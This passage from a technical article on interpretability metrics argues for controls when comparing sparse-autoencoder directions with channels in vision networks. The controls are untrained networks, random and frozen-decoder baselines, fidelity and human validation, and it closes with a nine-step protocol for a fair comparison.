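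$$\text{gain from training}=(S_{\text{dir}}-S_{\text{chan}})_{\text{trained}}-(S_{\text{dir}}-S_{\text{chan}})_{\text{untrained}}.$$

Suppose that directions score 0.92 and channels 0.85 in a trained network, and 0.83 and 0.78 in an untrained copy. Directions lead by 0.07 in the trained network, but 0.05 of that lead was present before training, which leaves 0.02. Calculating these gaps with *D* as well would be better, because scores are compressed near the ceiling.

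*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), previously titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, reports a parallel finding for language models, summarized in its title. Automated scores for language models usually test written explanations instead of comparing images, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to the MIS. But the same failure could occur in vision, and the remedy requires only one more dictionary, trained on a network with random weights.

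### Random directions

Comparing with an untrained network tests whether training matters, and comparing with random directions in a trained network tests whether the dictionary algorithm matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether SAEs do better than random baselines, and a comparison with channels should answer that question too.

The simplest control replaces a layer's channels with the same number of random perpendicular directions. This keeps all the information in the layer and changes only the axes. If the random directions score as well as the channels, beating the channels means little.

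A stricter control for an SAE is to freeze its decoder at random directions and train only the encoder. This SAE still represents each input with a few active directions, so any remaining advantage of a normal SAE must come from the directions it learned. In the study of Earth embeddings described earlier, an SAE with a frozen random decoder achieved much of the normal SAE's monosemanticity score. We know of no MIS results for frozen decoders or for random directions in a convolutional layer.

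### Nobody has validated the score on SAE directions

We know of no published test that compares the MIS with human answers on SAE directions. The 767 units in the IMI dataset and the 168 that Zimmermann and colleagues selected for their later experiment are all units of the networks themselves, not SAE directions. Klindt and colleagues note that the human data behind their index has the same limitation.

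The correlation of 0.80 on channels doesn't rule out a bias between channels and directions. The MIS could rank features well within each group, yet score directions 0.03 higher than channels that people find equally easy. A correlation within either group wouldn't reveal this offset, but the offset would decide a close comparison. It could arise, for instance, if directions are more specific than channels and DreamSim overrates how much a narrow set of images helps people.

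A direct test fits one equation to both kinds of unit:

$$\mathrm{HIS}=a+b\,\mathrm{MIS}+c\,K,$$

where *K* is 1 for a direction and 0 for a channel. The coefficient *c* shows how much better or worse people do on directions than on channels with the same MIS. If *c* is close to zero, the machine score treats the two kinds alike. If *c* is −0.03, the score overrates directions by three points of human accuracy.

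The human answers that Colin and colleagues collected in 2024 could provide a first test without new raters. They cover the matching task for both channels and dictionary directions in ResNet-50 and VGG16, so the test would only require calculating the MIS for the same units and images, though an SAE would still need a separate test.

### The information a dictionary leaves out

A layer's channels contain everything that the next layer receives, while a dictionary only approximates it. Leaving out features that are hard to understand can raise the dictionary's average score. Suppose a layer has ten equally important features, five clear and five obscure. A dictionary that represents only the clear ones may average 0.95, while the channels represent all ten, so the comparison favours the dictionary because it omits half of the layer's features.

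For this reason, an interpretability score needs a measure of reconstruction beside it. For their GoogLeNet SAEs, Zimmermann and colleagues report fidelity, which they measure relative to a random model. If *L* is the classification loss, a measure of this kind is

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

It is 1 if the replacement does no harm and 0 if the network becomes no better than random.

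Fidelity can be high even when the SAE makes the model's predictions considerably worse. Guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of about 6.9, so if the SAE raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.6, fidelity is still 0.90. The loss and the classification accuracy are therefore worth reporting as well.

The GoogLeNet chart covers fidelities from roughly 0.80 to 1, but the paper gives none for ResNet-50, where the SAEs had their clear advantage.

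A comparison with a sparse version of the channels would be fairer. If an SAE uses 35 directions per input, researchers can keep the 35 strongest channels for each input, set the rest to zero and measure fidelity in the same way. This shows whether the SAE preserves more of the layer than the same number of channels.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The steps below combine these controls. Their order matters because several choices are convincing only if researchers make them before seeing any scores.

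1. **Choose the layer and split the images.** Use a complete layer, not one branch of it. Train the dictionary on one part of the images and calculate all scores on another, so that it can't gain from clusters that exist only in its training images.

2. **Train several dictionaries.** Include one with as many directions as the layer has channels, and repeat each setting with different random starting weights. Colin and colleagues did this for their transformer SAEs in 2026 and reported reconstruction quality, dead directions and stability between runs.

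3. **Fix the rules for units.** Apply the same minimum number of active images to channels and directions. Report how many units each rule removes, give the average with and without them, and add the lower bound that counts every missing unit at chance. Merge near-duplicates before averaging.

4. **Also compare units that do similar work.** For a fixed set of photographs, take the three channels and the three directions that matter most to the network's prediction on each one. Colin and colleagues used this method to choose comparable directions across models, and it would work equally well within one layer. It prevents a dictionary from winning with thousands of clear directions that the network hardly uses.

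5. **Treat the activations alike.** Use the same ReLU, the same averaging over positions and the same ranking rule. Break ties at random with a recorded seed, or rank images by the values before the ReLU. Then run the test with thresholded channels to see how much ties change the score.

6. **Score more than the extremes.** Calculate the MIS and the average gap *D* at several activation ranks, with at least two similarity models that are unrelated to the network. Repeat the calculation with uninformative strong images to get a baseline for every unit. If the comparison also involves written labels, different models should write and grade them.

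7. **Run the random controls.** Score an untrained copy of the network with its own dictionary, random perpendicular directions in the trained layer, and an SAE with a frozen decoder.

8. **Plot the score against fidelity.** Show every dictionary, not just the best one. The channels belong on the same chart, both complete and cut down to the dictionary's L0.

9. **Test both kinds of unit on people.** Draw 100 channels and 100 directions at random and collect 30 answers for each in the matching task, with weak images from classes similar to those of the strong ones. Mix both kinds in every rater's trials without saying which is which, so that differences between raters can't favour one side. On some further trials, replace the strong references with uninformative images to measure elimination. At the 2023 study's cost of about 16 dollars per unit, the main test would cost around 3,200 dollars.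 Most of the disagreement between the MIS and people on channels appears to be sampling noise of 7 to 8 points per unit. If the same holds for directions, 100 units of each kind would pin down the offset *c* to within about 2 points either way. That is precise enough to check a lead like the one on ResNet-50 but not a difference of 0.01.
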